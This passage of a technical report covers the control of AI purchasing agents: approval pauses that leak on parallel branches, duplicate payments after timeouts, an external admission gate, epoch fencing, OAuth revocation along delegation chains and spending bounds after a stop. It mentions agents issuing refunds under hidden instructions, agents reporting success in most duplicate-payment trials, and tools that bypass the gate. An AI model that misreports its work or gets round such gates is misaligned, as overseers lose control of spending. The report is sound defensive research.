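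Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. Khan found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, covering approvals, resuming and cancellation. None describes an action taking effect while a person was deciding on it, though victims might not notice this or might blame the tool.

### Retrying after a timeout

An agent can also pay twice because the model itself retries the payment. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine newer models in 25,930 trials, using simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. In many trials a request timed out and the agent had to decide what to do next.

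When a request times out, it may have failed, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or it may still be in transit. If only the reply was lost, a careful agent can check and find that the action, such as a charge, went through. The strongest models, when told to act exactly once, repeated the action in 0.5% of these trials, compared with 18% for weaker models. If the request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the strongest models repeated the action in 56% of trials before the original request arrived. When the network delivered one request twice, the action took effect twice in 74% of trials.

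Li proves that better checking alone cannot rule out duplicate actions. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must at some point send the request again. If the first request was only slow and arrives after that, the action happens twice. Nothing the agent could see before resending would show whether the first request was lost or slow. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

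The remedy is an *idempotency key*, a fixed identifier that lets a service detect a repeated request. When every service in the simulation accepted such keys, the agents used them in 98% of trials, and the share of trials with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. Having ordinary software create the key is therefore safer than leaving it to the model.

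The person stopping a purchase faces the same uncertainty, because a payment missing from the bank's records at 10:01 may still appear at 10:02. The agent's own report won't resolve this either. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### What Temporal fixes

Many developers would respond to double payments by moving the job to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a crashed job can continue where it left off. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, one of the best known of these engines.

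Temporal prevented the double execution. Khan let a job complete an action, shut down the worker program while the job was waiting for approval, and started a new worker, which had to replay the job's history. Temporal gave the new worker the recorded result of the action, and the action took effect only once. (He had turned off automatic retries, so the test doesn't cover a payment that succeeds just before a crash, with no record of its success, and that Temporal then tries again.)

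Temporal's approval pause worked no better than those in the agent frameworks. An action on a parallel branch took effect while the job was waiting for a decision, and a later rejection could not undo it. This behavior does not contradict Temporal's documentation, which never suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly report back to Temporal, because they learn of the cancellation when they report. A tool that did not report back completed its action after the job had received the cancellation. An action that timed out also took effect afterwards. A purchasing firm could reasonably use Temporal to avoid paying twice when a job resumes, but it would still need something else to hold payments back.

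### Why a parallel action needs a separate check

Khan argues that there are only three ways to deal with the sibling leak. He assumes that branches run at the same time, that each can act independently, and that an approval step pauses only its own branch. In the first, nothing delays the licence payment while the laptop is waiting for approval, so the payment can go out before the manager decides, which is the leak. In the second, the framework's own schedule delays the payment, but then the two branches are taking turns and the job loses the speed it gained by running them together. In the third, a component outside the schedule checks for a decision at the moment of payment. Khan calls this an admission point, and this report calls it a gate.

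Most firms would probably accept software that made one payment at a time, provided that searches and price comparisons still ran in parallel. But making payments one at a time solves only the problem of approvals, since an interrupted tool can still act after a cancellation or a timeout.

The argument doesn't show that the gate must be outside the framework, because the framework's developers could build one in. Khan's reasons for an outside gate are practical. A firm may run several frameworks in several versions, and one gate can cover them all without waiting for each maintainer to fix the problem. An outside gate also doesn't depend on the scheduler that caused the leak.

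### One payment through SoundGate

Khan's own gate, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agent. The developer puts a wrapper around each tool that can change something in the outside world, and the wrapper must get permission from the gate before the tool acts. A $2,400 payment for a printer, invoice 881, would go through it like this:

1. **Submit.** The wrapper sends the gate the job's ID, an identifier for the payment such as "pay-invoice-881", and a note that the payment needs approval. It has not yet contacted the bank.
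2. **Check.** The gate looks up whether anyone has cancelled the job, whether it has already released this payment, and whether anyone has rejected it. If so, it refuses and gives the reason.
3. **Hold.** Otherwise it stores the payment as pending and tells the wrapper to wait.
4. **Decide.** A person approves or rejects the payment. The decision carries a code made with a secret key, so that an agent without the key cannot forge an approval.
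5. **Release or refuse.** If the person approves and nobody has cancelled the job in the meantime, the gate releases the payment and the wrapper contacts the bank. If the person rejects it, the gate also refuses every later attempt.
6. **Remember.** The gate keeps the identifier of the released payment. If the framework restarts the step and submits the payment again, the gate refuses it as a duplicate.
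7. **Fence.** If the firm cancels the job, the gate drops everything it is holding for that job and refuses anything the job submits later, including submissions from a thread that is still running.

The gate holds only the action that needs approval, and the rest of the job continues. For example, while a laptop payment waits for approval, a licence payment in the same job goes through immediately unless the developer has marked it as needing approval too.

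The gate does not check a payment again after releasing it, so if it releases a payment just before 10:00 and the firm cancels at 10:00, the wrapper may still contact the bank afterwards. Some purchases take effect in more than one step. A card payment, for example, has an authorisation and a later capture, and the gate has to check each separately. If someone approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the authorisation stays in place until someone cancels it.

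The identifier should stay the same when the software tries again, as an invoice number does. If the wrapper invents a new identifier for each attempt, the gate can't detect a repeat. If two invoices share an identifier, the gate refuses the second. The wrapper can also send the identifier to the bank as an idempotency key, to prevent a duplicate payment if the network delivers the request twice after the gate has released it.

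If the wrapper crashes after the gate has released the payment but before contacting the bank, the gate will refuse the next attempt as a duplicate, and the supplier won't get paid. This is usually better than paying twice, but someone needs to compare the gate's list of released payments with the bank's records.

In Khan's tests, SoundGate prevented every failure he had found in the six frameworks, as long as the action went through the gate. When he routed the 1,200 live runs through it, no action took effect during a pause. It also stopped all the refunds from the hidden-instruction test and held back the parallel action in Temporal.

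A gate that refused everything would pass those tests too, so Khan checked that it let legitimate actions through. He ran 20 retail tasks from τ-bench both with and without the gate, and approved each action immediately. All 20 actions that reached the gate went ahead, with a typical delay of 1.1 milliseconds in tasks that took over half a minute. The agent's score differed between the two runs on 8 of the 20 tasks, and was higher with the gate on 3 of those 8. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. This is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect.

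For payments, the gate should also save its decisions to disk before it replies. Saving to disk raised the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, and the gate could still handle about 12,000 actions per second from 128 clients. After Khan killed and restarted the gate, it still had its records of which actions it had released and which jobs were cancelled. It loses actions that are waiting for approval, so the agent's software has to submit those again.

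If the gate is down, the wrapper does not act, so an outage stops all purchasing. An approval request that nobody answers also waits forever unless the firm adds a timer that rejects it. Khan built and tested such a timer.

Even a small gate can contain dangerous mistakes. During development, Khan found that an agent could resubmit a held action marked as not needing approval. The gate would release the action but leave the old request in place, so a later approval would release the action a second time. He fixed this and then proved that a mathematical model of the gate follows the safety rules. Extensive tests found no difference between the model and the actual program.

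### Fencing by epoch number

SoundGate cancels one job at a time, but a single purchasing authority may cover many jobs, including some the firm has lost track of. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this with an *epoch number*. Each version of an authority has a number, and every request made under that version carries it. The gate stores the lowest number it will accept, and the firm withdraws the authority by raising that minimum.

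Suppose a firm is furnishing an office under authority number 7:

- At 14:00 the gate accepts a $500 order for chairs, which carries number 7, and sends it to the supplier.
- At 14:02 the firm withdraws the authority. The gate will now accept only number 8 or higher.
- At 14:03 a worker program that everyone has forgotten submits a $700 order for desks with number 7. The gate refuses it.
- At 14:04 the firm issues a new authority, number 8, and the gate accepts an order for lamps under it.
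- At 14:05 the supplier confirms the chairs.

The fence stopped the order for desks even though nobody knew that the worker was still running. It did not stop the order for chairs, because the gate had accepted it before the withdrawal. Kafka behaved the same way when Santos-Grueiro withdrew a permission just after the check. Requests can arrive at almost the same moment as a fence, so Zhu and Wang require the gate to process acceptances and fences in a single sequence, which places each request clearly before or after the fence. Zhan and colleagues do this with a software lock. Their gateway takes the lock to make its final check on an action, and a stop command has to take the same lock.

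The number must come from a signed permission, because otherwise an old worker could write 8 on its request. Each authority also needs its own series of numbers, or withdrawing one department's authority would stop another department's purchases.

The fence also helps when the software can't tell whether a payment went through. Zhu and Wang give an example of a budget that allows two paid actions, one each for workers A and B. B uses its share. A sends a payment request and gets no reply, so after a while the software assumes the request has failed and returns A's share to the budget. B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through, which makes three payments on a budget for two.

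No waiting time would make the refund safe, for the reason Li's proof gives. Zhu and Wang would keep the money reserved until a trusted record at the gate shows either that the payment succeeded, or that the gate never accepted it and a fence now prevents it from doing so. Without the fence, the gate could still accept the payment after the record showed none. If the record never shows either outcome, the money stays reserved, or the firm writes it off as permanently unavailable under that budget. Zhu and Wang checked these rules on small models and in crash tests with databases, but not with a real payment provider.

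Some firms will need fences at several providers at once. In Zhu and Wang's design for this, each provider signs a receipt for anything it accepted before its fence took effect.

When an agent's software abandons a plan, it tells the server running the language model to stop, but text that the server has already produced may still arrive. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that 170 tokens (short pieces of text) from abandoned requests arrived after the stop in 18 trials. None arrived once they added an epoch number to the model's output and checked it again at delivery. Late text could matter for purchasing if it completed an instruction to pay. However, their system leaves actions in the outside world to the agent's software, so the firm would still need a gate for payments.

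### When one tool bypasses the gate

Everything so far assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate. Suppose a developer wraps the payment and ordering tools but forgets an old tool that contacts the courier directly. When the firm cancels the job, the gate blocks new payments and orders, but the old tool keeps booking deliveries. The gate's records will look as if the stop worked, because those bookings never reach the gate.

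Khan's wrapper took only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs one is harder. His program searches the code for direct calls to such tools, but it can miss calls that the software assembles while running and calls inside other companies' code. Models can also call tools that don't exist, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs. If a framework passes unknown requests to a general-purpose handler, that handler needs a wrapper too.

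A stronger approach is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. The forgotten courier tool then gets a network error the first time it runs, so the developer finds the mistake without the tool making an unwanted booking. Khan ran the five Python frameworks under this restriction. The gate still worked in each, and the operating system refused a connection from an unwrapped tool.

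A tool under this restriction can't reach the bank either, even after the gate has approved a payment. A component on the gate's side has to send the payment and should hold the bank credentials. Zhu and Wang make the related point that epoch numbers are no use at the gate if an old worker has its own login for the provider. Taking such logins back is a separate problem, because other agents may already have copies.

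Network restrictions also do not stop actions that start with a file. Some firms pay suppliers by saving a payment file in a shared folder, from which another program uploads it to the bank. A tool that can write to that folder can make a payment without opening a network connection. Khan tested further restrictions on files, shared memory and communication between local programs. They blocked all three routes, which an unwrapped tool could otherwise use. A firm could instead put the gate's check in the program that uploads the file.

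### The queued $12,000 payment

Item (b) in the invented example is a $12,000 payment waiting in the firm's own queue and due to go out at 10:05. If the firm has a gate in the right place, the person who orders the stop at 10:00 raises the epoch number for the $60,000 authority. At 10:05 the worker program takes the payment from the queue and submits it with the old number, but the gate refuses it. The second department's purchases continue because they come under a different authority.

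The worker should run the check immediately before it contacts the bank. If the firm's software checks the gate when it queues the payment, the gate may release the payment at 09:50, and a fence at 10:00 would be too late to stop it. The queue entry must also keep the number of the authority under which the agent created it. If the worker attached the current number when it sent the payment, an old payment would be treated as newly authorised.

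Without a gate, someone has to delete the entry or pause the queue before 10:05. They should check whether the worker has already loaded the payment, since some workers collect a batch in advance. If it has, they need to stop the worker, then ask the bank whether anything has arrived. Even with a gate, the firm should delete the entry so that the worker doesn't keep trying to send it.

Once the firm confirms that the gate never released the payment, the $12,000 returns to the budget. With the $9,000 from the unsent order, this brings the unspent amount to $37,000, which the firm should freeze. The freeze doesn't bind the outside delivery agent, whose purchases don't pass through the firm's gate. That agent can still use its token to spend $16,000 until 11:00.

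## Withdrawing credentials down the chain

The firm's gate can't stop the delivery agent in item (f), so the firm has to get the companies that accept the agent's token to refuse it. How soon they refuse it depends on the kind of token, who issued it and whether the delivery agent has already passed on some of its authority.

Most such tokens follow OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act for someone at an online service without knowing that person's password. An *issuer*, which OAuth calls an authorisation server, creates the token. The agent presents it to a service, such as a haulier's booking system, which accepts or rejects it. An *access token* lets its holder act at the service. When it expires, the holder can get a new one from the issuer by using a *refresh token*, which can't itself be used to book or buy anything.

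### Revoking one token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for withdrawing a token. The program that holds the token sends the request to the issuer. The issuer checks that it gave the token to that program, then marks the token as invalid. Each request names one token.

The standard is mainly for cleanup, such as after someone logs out or uninstalls an app, and is awkward to use as an emergency stop. The program that holds the token has to make the request, so a firm can't use the standard to cut off a delivery agent that doesn't cooperate. The firm would have to withdraw the underlying permission, or *grant*, at the issuer, which OAuth allows but this standard doesn't describe.

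Issuers must let programs revoke refresh tokens, but are only advised to let them revoke access tokens. At the printing service documented in ezeep's *Token Revocation*, nobody can revoke an access token, which lasts for up to an hour. A program that has revoked its refresh token is supposed to stop using the access token too, even if it still works, but an agent that the firm is trying to stop may keep using it.

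A success message from the issuer does not prove that a working token has been revoked, because the issuer sends the same message when the token it receives was already invalid. A firm that sends the wrong token by mistake may therefore think it has cut an agent off. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the sender has to assume that the token still works.

A service may keep accepting a token after the issuer has revoked it. Some tokens are reference numbers that the service looks up with the issuer each time an agent presents one, so revocation takes effect at the next lookup. Other tokens are self-contained. They include their own permissions and expiry time, and the service checks the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. Revoking a self-contained token changes the issuer's records, but the service keeps accepting it until it expires or the service receives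 a separate message to refuse it.

### Why later tokens survive

When an issuer revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. This doesn't revoke tokens from other grants. According to Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke* page, which documents a commercial product, a client with access tokens from several grants has to revoke them separately.

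A delegation chain produces many separate tokens. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an exchange in which an agent presents its own credential and the user's token, and the issuer creates a new token that names each separately. This is better for record-keeping than letting the agent pose as the user. But the new token has its own expiry time, and the 2013 standard lets each issuer decide whether revoking one token also ends related ones. If the next agent exchanges its token for another at a different company's issuer, the firm's own issuer may have no record of the new token.

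Refresh tokens can make this worse. A subagent that has a refresh token from an earlier exchange can keep getting new access tokens indefinitely after the firm withdraws the orchestrator's authority, unless the issuer rechecks the whole chain at each renewal.

Revoking an agent's tokens also leaves its account in place, so the agent may be able to request new tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a sign-in standards body, distinguishes revocation from permanently removing an agent's identity and its permissions everywhere.

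### Proposals for revoking a whole chain

Several proposals from 2026 would let one request withdraw many tokens. They are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents, not standards, and lapse within six months unless someone posts a new version.

Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a request that makes an issuer revoke all of a user's tokens and require the user to sign in again. This request is better suited to a stolen account than to a suspicious supplier, because it would also cut off every other job that agents were doing for that user.

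*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a revocation request in which the sender names an agent, gives a reason and specifies how many levels of subagents to include, from none to all. The issuer replies with a list of the agents it cut off, the number of tokens it revoked and any failures. In the draft's example, one request cuts off an agent and its three subagents and revokes 15 tokens.

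The request can also suspend an agent for a set time or remove only some of its permissions. A firm could, for example, take away an agent's power to buy but leave its power to cancel. However, the draft doesn't specify what the issuer must record at each hand-over, so it doesn't explain how the issuer would know who the subagents are. It also doesn't define the notice that services should receive, and its security section is still blank.

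Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, fills in much of this. The design works as follows:

1. At each hand-over, a central registry records the new token's ID, the ID of the token it came from, who issued it, when, and which actions it allows.
2. To stop a chain, someone revokes a token and asks for its descendants to be included.
3. The enforcement software finds every token that descends from the revoked one and adds them all to the list of revoked tokens in one indivisible step.
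4. A coordinator sends a notice to every running agent that holds one of these tokens. Each agent has to confirm, normally within 30 seconds if they are all in one region.
5. If an agent doesn't confirm, the software records its state as unknown and alerts a person.

The software must also record how far each agent has got. If an agent has taken an irreversible step but hasn't finished the job, the software halts it at once and a person has to review the case. This could apply to an agent that has paid for goods but not yet arranged to collect them. An agent in an unknown state gets the same treatment.

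Sato's design closes only part of the gap in revocation across long chains, although Sato presents it as closing the whole gap. According to the draft, updating the registry doesn't guarantee that running agents have received the notice, and it can't terminate an agent nobody can reach. The improvement is that a person learns which agents haven't confirmed. The design also needs every company in the chain to use a registry that can trace the tokens, which a firm can't expect of a haulier it has only just found.

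What happens without shared records is clear from an example in Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*. One company's agent delegates to a second agent in the same company, which delegates to a third agent at another company. If the first company follows only its own records, it revokes the second agent and misses the third. *VERA* would have companies sign a record of each hand-over so that others can work out who has lost authority, but it leaves the delivery of notices to other systems. (A cascade can also go too far and cut off an agent with a second, independent source of authority.)

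| Proposal | What one request withdraws | How the issuer finds tokens further down | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodderstedt and colleagues | One token, and related ones if the issuer's policy includes them | Not specified | None; published in 2013 |
| Parecki | All of one user's tokens | By user | August 29, 2026 |
| Chen and Su | One agent's tokens and, optionally, its subagents' | Not specified | October 29, 2026 |
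| Sato | One token and all its descendants | A registry of each token's parent | December 9, 2026 |

The dates apply to the versions described here. Two have already passed, so a developer would need to look for a newer version before building on either of those proposals.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow without the issuer

With the tokens described so far, an agent has to contact an issuer to get a narrower token for a subagent. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the agent narrow a token itself by adding restrictions, which nobody can then remove. Suppose the delivery agent's token allows transport bookings up to $16,000 until 11:00. The agent could add "only with this haulier, up to $3,000, until 10:30" and give the resulting token to a booking agent.

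Macaroons achieve this with a chain of codes:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad s_j = \text{HMAC}(s_{j-1}, c_j)$$

Here $K$ is a secret key, $id$ identifies the original token and $c_j$ is the $j$-th restriction. HMAC produces a short code from a key and a text, and nobody can practically run it backwards. The token contains $id$, all the restrictions and only the latest code. A holder can use the latest code as the key to add a restriction, but can't recover the earlier code needed to remove one. A service that has $K$ recalculates the whole chain and compares the last code with the one in the token. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check them without having a secret key.

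This is fast and keeps working when the issuer is down. But the issuer doesn't see the new tokens, so it has no list of who holds them and can't notify those agents. South calls revocation in such designs "largely unsolved". If a user withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the withdrawal to tokens that other agents have already narrowed and handed on.

Such tokens can still be revoked. Every narrowed copy contains the original token's identifier, so a service that has put this identifier on a list of refused tokens will refuse all the copies, including those the issuer has never seen. It is hard to get the list to every service in time, and to make services check it when the appeal of these tokens is that services can accept them without asking anyone. Refusing the original identifier also stops every agent using a copy, so to stop just one haulier's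 booking agent, the firm would need to identify that agent's copy.

The shared budget still needs its own control, such as a single payment account that enforces the $16,000 limit, because the delivery agent could make ten copies that each allow $3,000. Time is easier to control because a copy can't outlast the original token, so all ten would expire by 11:00.

Few firms will encounter these formats yet. In March, Kolhe (2026) wrote in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that no major identity provider supported either one natively. Ordinary self-contained OAuth tokens already have part of the same problem, because a service can accept them without contacting the issuer.

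### Checking, notifying and expiring

Three main methods shorten the time between revoking a token and services refusing it. The service can check every use with the issuer, the issuer can push a notice to the service, or the token can expire quickly unless the issuer renews it.

Checking a credential with its issuer at every use gives the shortest delay before a withdrawal takes effect, but it slows each action and makes every purchase depend on the issuer. It may also reduce privacy. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) warns that a sign-in provider handling an agent's access to many services can track what the agent does across them. A supplier's competitors, for example, might find it useful to know how often a firm's buying agent visits that supplier.

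Pushed notices use almost no resources until someone revokes a token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines a way for one company to send them to another. However, a service that doesn't receive the notice keeps accepting the revoked token, and the sender may not find out.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested revocation on 16 rented servers. Eight gateways controlled access to files and a database, and two receivers passed revocation notices on to four gateways each. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, but the experimenters had cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 forbidden calls went through. A second set of 30 rounds on new servers gave identical results. No forbidden calls went through when the link was working or after the experimenters had restored it.

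The share of calls that got through reflects the design, which put about half the calls behind the broken link, so it doesn't estimate how often notices fail in practice. But the sender had an acknowledgement for every notice while half the gateways were still open. A firm should therefore ask for confirmation from the system that will refuse the token, not only from the system that received the message.

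Liu and Yu's team also ran a live agent on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. When the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it didn't, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or data 145 times. Agents tend to give up fairly soon once their calls are refused, but otherwise continue the task.

A service can also request notices at intervals. In another test by the same team, a gateway that relied on this method kept accepting calls until its receiver requested the notices, and then refused all 225 calls. But a later request doesn't recover a pushed notice that the receiver acknowledged and then failed to pass on, because the sender no longer has it queued.

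When credentials expire quickly, the issuer can withdraw one by declining to renew it, so no revocation message has to arrive. A standards proposal, IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2025), uses short-lived signed tokens to carry a user's identity and authority through a series of programs. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a variant called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a subagent's credential depends on regular proof that its parent is still active. This suits chains because stopping the parent's signal stops its descendants without anyone having to find them. But if the parent crashes, its subagents lose their authority even though nobody wanted to stop them.

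A firm can mix these methods according to risk. In *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a central service approves every use of a high-risk tool, so no further use gets through once it has revoked the chain. For medium-risk tools, agents check at regular intervals, and the exposure is the interval multiplied by how fast the agent works. Low-risk tools get only an audit afterwards. A purchasing chain might treat payments and firm bookings as high-risk and price searches as low-risk.

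### Revocation as a problem of stale copies

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares revoking a credential to a problem in computer hardware. Each processor core keeps its own copy of data it uses often, and when one core changes the data, the other copies become out of date. Hardware designers have spent decades studying how to remove these stale copies. The paper treats a token as a local copy of a permission and a revocation as a change to the original.

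In Parakhin's model, an agent can be in one of four states for each permission: it can delegate the permission, it is the only holder, it is one of several holders, or it has no valid permission. Parakhin shows that these correspond to the four states in a standard hardware protocol by matching the possible changes of state one by one. The match isn't exact, because permissions can expire or run out, which has no equivalent in the hardware states. The model also includes in-between states, such as "revocation sent but not yet confirmed", because an agent can do unauthorised work during them.

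Parakhin then compares four strategies. Write $v$ for the agent's speed in actions per unit of time. The most an agent can do after a revocation is:

- $v \times$ network delay, if the issuer pushes a notice;
- $v \times$ (network delay + checking interval), if the agent checks at intervals;
- $v \times$ token life, if the token just expires;
- $n$, if the token is good for only $n$ actions and then needs renewing.

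The last limit, on the number of actions, doesn't depend on the agent's speed. If an agent has used $k$ of its $n$ actions when the issuer revokes the permission, it has $n-k$ left. A fast agent uses them up sooner, but then it has to ask for a new token and the issuer refuses. South had already suggested limiting credentials by number of uses. Parakhin adds a connection to a known hardware method and a comparison with the alternatives.

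The comparison is a simulation that measures time in abstract ticks and runs each strategy ten times in each scenario. The table gives the average number of unauthorised actions.

| Scenario | Pushed notice | Checks at intervals | Expiry | Limited number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast agent, 100 actions per tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Ten banking agents in a three-level chain | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
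| Five agents that suddenly speed up | 108 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16 |

Parakhin emphasises the fast agent, for which limiting the number of uses cuts unauthorised actions by a factor of 120 compared with expiry. This follows directly from the settings: 100 actions per tick for 60 ticks is 6,000, and the other token allowed 50 actions. The simulation confirms that the program follows the formulas, but it is not evidence about real agents. (One prediction also looks inconsistent. The calculation for checking at intervals uses a network delay of 1 tick, although the scenario specifies 5.)

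The gap between expiry and limited use is even less informative in the scenario where agents speed up. The tokens there lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire.

In the banking scenario, which is closest to a purchasing chain, pushed notices did best, and limiting the number of uses did slightly worse than expiry. The agents acted at most about once every two ticks, so a 60-use limit hardly constrained them. Expiry did well because the tokens were due to expire only 20 ticks after the revocation. The best method depends on how fast the agents act and how long their tokens have left.

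Limiting the number of times a token can be used adds overhead, which Parakhin puts at 2% for a 50-use token because one action in 50 requires a renewal. This understates the delay for the fast agent, which completes 50 actions in half a tick. If a renewal takes a full tick, the agent spends two-thirds of its time waiting unless it can request the next token early.

The number of actions is also the wrong thing to limit for purchases, because fifty orders for pens matter less than one for a lorry. Parakhin acknowledges that the limit covers how many actions an agent takes, not how much harm each does. A purchasing token could instead cap spending at a small amount, say $2,000, and the agent would go back to the issuer once it had spent that.

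### A bound on spending after a stop

The same reasoning gives a limit in money. Suppose that when the stop begins, token $i$ has $L_i$ minutes left before it expires, and $D_i$ is the time until every service that accepts the token has acted on the revocation notice. The agent can spend with the token only until the earlier of these, so it has $\min(L_i, D_i)$ minutes. If its spending rate can't exceed $r_i$ dollars per minute, it can spend at most $r_i \times \min(L_i, D_i)$. Adding up the live tokens, and capping the total at the remaining budget $B$, gives

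$$\text{spending after the stop} \le \min\left(B,\ \sum_i r_i \min(L_i, D_i)\right)$$

If a notice never arrives, $D_i$ is infinite and only the expiry time counts.

The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- The issuer must refuse renewals from the moment of the stop, or $L_i$ starts again with each new token.
- The sum has to include every live token. If agents can narrow tokens offline, the firm may not know how many copies exist, so the rate limit has to cover all the copies of a token together.
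- Something outside the agent has to enforce the budget across all the tokens, or $B$ isn't really a cap.
- The spending rate must be a limit that a service enforces. An agent that usually spends $100 a minute can still place one $10,000 order.

The bound also leaves out orders that a provider accepted before the stop and carries out later.

### The $16,000 token

The delivery agent's token in item (f) had 60 minutes left at 10:00. Suppose the payment account behind it enforces both the $16,000 budget and a rate limit of $400 a minute, and the agent hasn't passed the token on. If no notice gets through, the formula gives 60 × $400 = $24,000, which is more than the budget, so the agent could spend the whole $16,000 in 40 minutes.

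If the firm had issued five-minute tokens and refused to renew them after 10:00, the agent could have spent at most $2,000, and less if its current token had been issued before 10:00. The table shows the limits for different notice delays, assuming the token was issued at 10:00.

| Time until services act on the notice | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $200 | $200 |
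| 2 minutes | $800 | $800 |
| 10 minutes | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Notice never arrives | $16,000 | $2,000 |

A shorter life makes no difference when notices arrive quickly. Its value is in limiting the damage when they are late or lost.

Without the rate limit, the table would be useless, because the agent could place a single $16,000 order at 10:01 with either token. The firm could get similar protection by giving each five-minute token its own $2,000 limit, which would cap spending after the stop at $2,000 however fast the agent worked.

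In the example, the token lasts until 11:00, so at 10:00 the firm should withdraw the grant at the issuer, including any refresh token, and ask the companies that accept the token to confirm that they refuse it. The firm should try to preserve the agent's power to cancel, because the same agent made the delivery booking in item (e). After the firm has stopped items (a) and (b), its records show $37,000 unspent, but it can count on only $21,000 of that until the companies confirm or the token expires. With five-minute tokens, it could have counted on $35,000 from the start.

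### When the issuer is unreachable

A firm could set its token life by dividing the loss it can tolerate by the rate at which the agent can spend. If it can tolerate losing $1,000 and the agent can spend $400 a minute, tokens should last no more than two and a half minutes. Renewals add little traffic, since an agent with a five-minute token needs about 12 an hour. The bigger drawback is that all purchasing then depends on the issuer responding every few minutes.

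Suppose the issuer fails at 10:00, just as the firm tries to withdraw the authority. The firm can't record the revocation, and no notices go out. With 60-minute self-contained tokens, the delivery agent can go on spending until 11:00. With five-minute tokens, it has to stop by 10:05, but so do the second department's agents, which nobody wanted to stop. Agents that renew their tokens halfway through could keep working through an interruption of up to two and a half minutes, and each token would still last at most five minutes.

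Services that check every use must immediately accept or refuse the token when the issuer doesn't answer. Accepting it (failing open) lets a revoked agent continue for as long as the outage lasts, while refusing it (failing closed) also stops legitimate purchases. In their gateway study, Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways and blocked the revocation path for 20% of them. When the gateways checked every use and failed closed, 20% of legitimate availability was lost. Checking every use took 600 messages per gateway, whether the gateways failed open or closed.

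In that simulation, pushing notices worked better when gateways could also recover missed notices from one another or from a shared log. This method let through an average of 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway and took 8 messages per gateway, with no loss of legitimate work. Reading a log every 10 seconds took 6 messages but let through about 51 calls. When the experimenters blocked half the gateways, the first method let through 1.7 calls and needed 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance. The models were simplified, so the ranking could change with real products.

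For a purchasing chain, failing closed is usually better for payments and new bookings, because a payment to a fraudulent supplier may be impossible to recover, which is worse than a late order for chairs. Price searches can fail open, since they don't spend anything. For cancellations, the firm needs another way to reach the supplier, even if it is only a telephone number, because a service that refuses every token during an outage also refuses the agent trying to cancel a delivery.

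## Cancelling or reversing a payment

Refusing an agent's token prevents new orders, but the firm may already have authorised a payment, for example by signing a mandate or a bank instruction. Whether anyone can still stop that payment depends on how far it has progressed and on the payment system's rules.

### Open and closed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires two signed mandates for every purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a payment mandate proves to the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

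Both mandates can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase that nobody has chosen yet, such as the permitted sellers and the highest price. A closed mandate authorises one particular checkout. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. Otherwise the purchase goes like this:

1. The user approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and the software behind the screen signs the open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
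2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the details of the checkout.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's payment details. The provider checks the limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, who checks them and starts the payment.
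6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Before step 3, a firm that controls the agent's signing key can stop the purchase by disabling the key, because nobody can close the mandates without it. After step 4, a working payment token exists, so the firm needs help from the credential provider, the merchant or the processor.

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates in the documentation last an hour. That suits a purchase the agent can make today, but an instruction to buy shoes when the price falls below $100 might need weeks. A firm could use a series of one-day mandates, but a person would have to approve each one. AP2 doesn't require an expiry, so a valid mandate may have none.

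An agent also may not present another open mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the last one. This rule is meant to prevent the agent from buying twice under one authorisation. It also helps during a stop, because each single-use mandate should leave at most one purchase to deal with. But the agent's own software has to follow the rule, and the protocol's security model treats the agent's language model as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, and requires the software to prevent the model from altering receipts.

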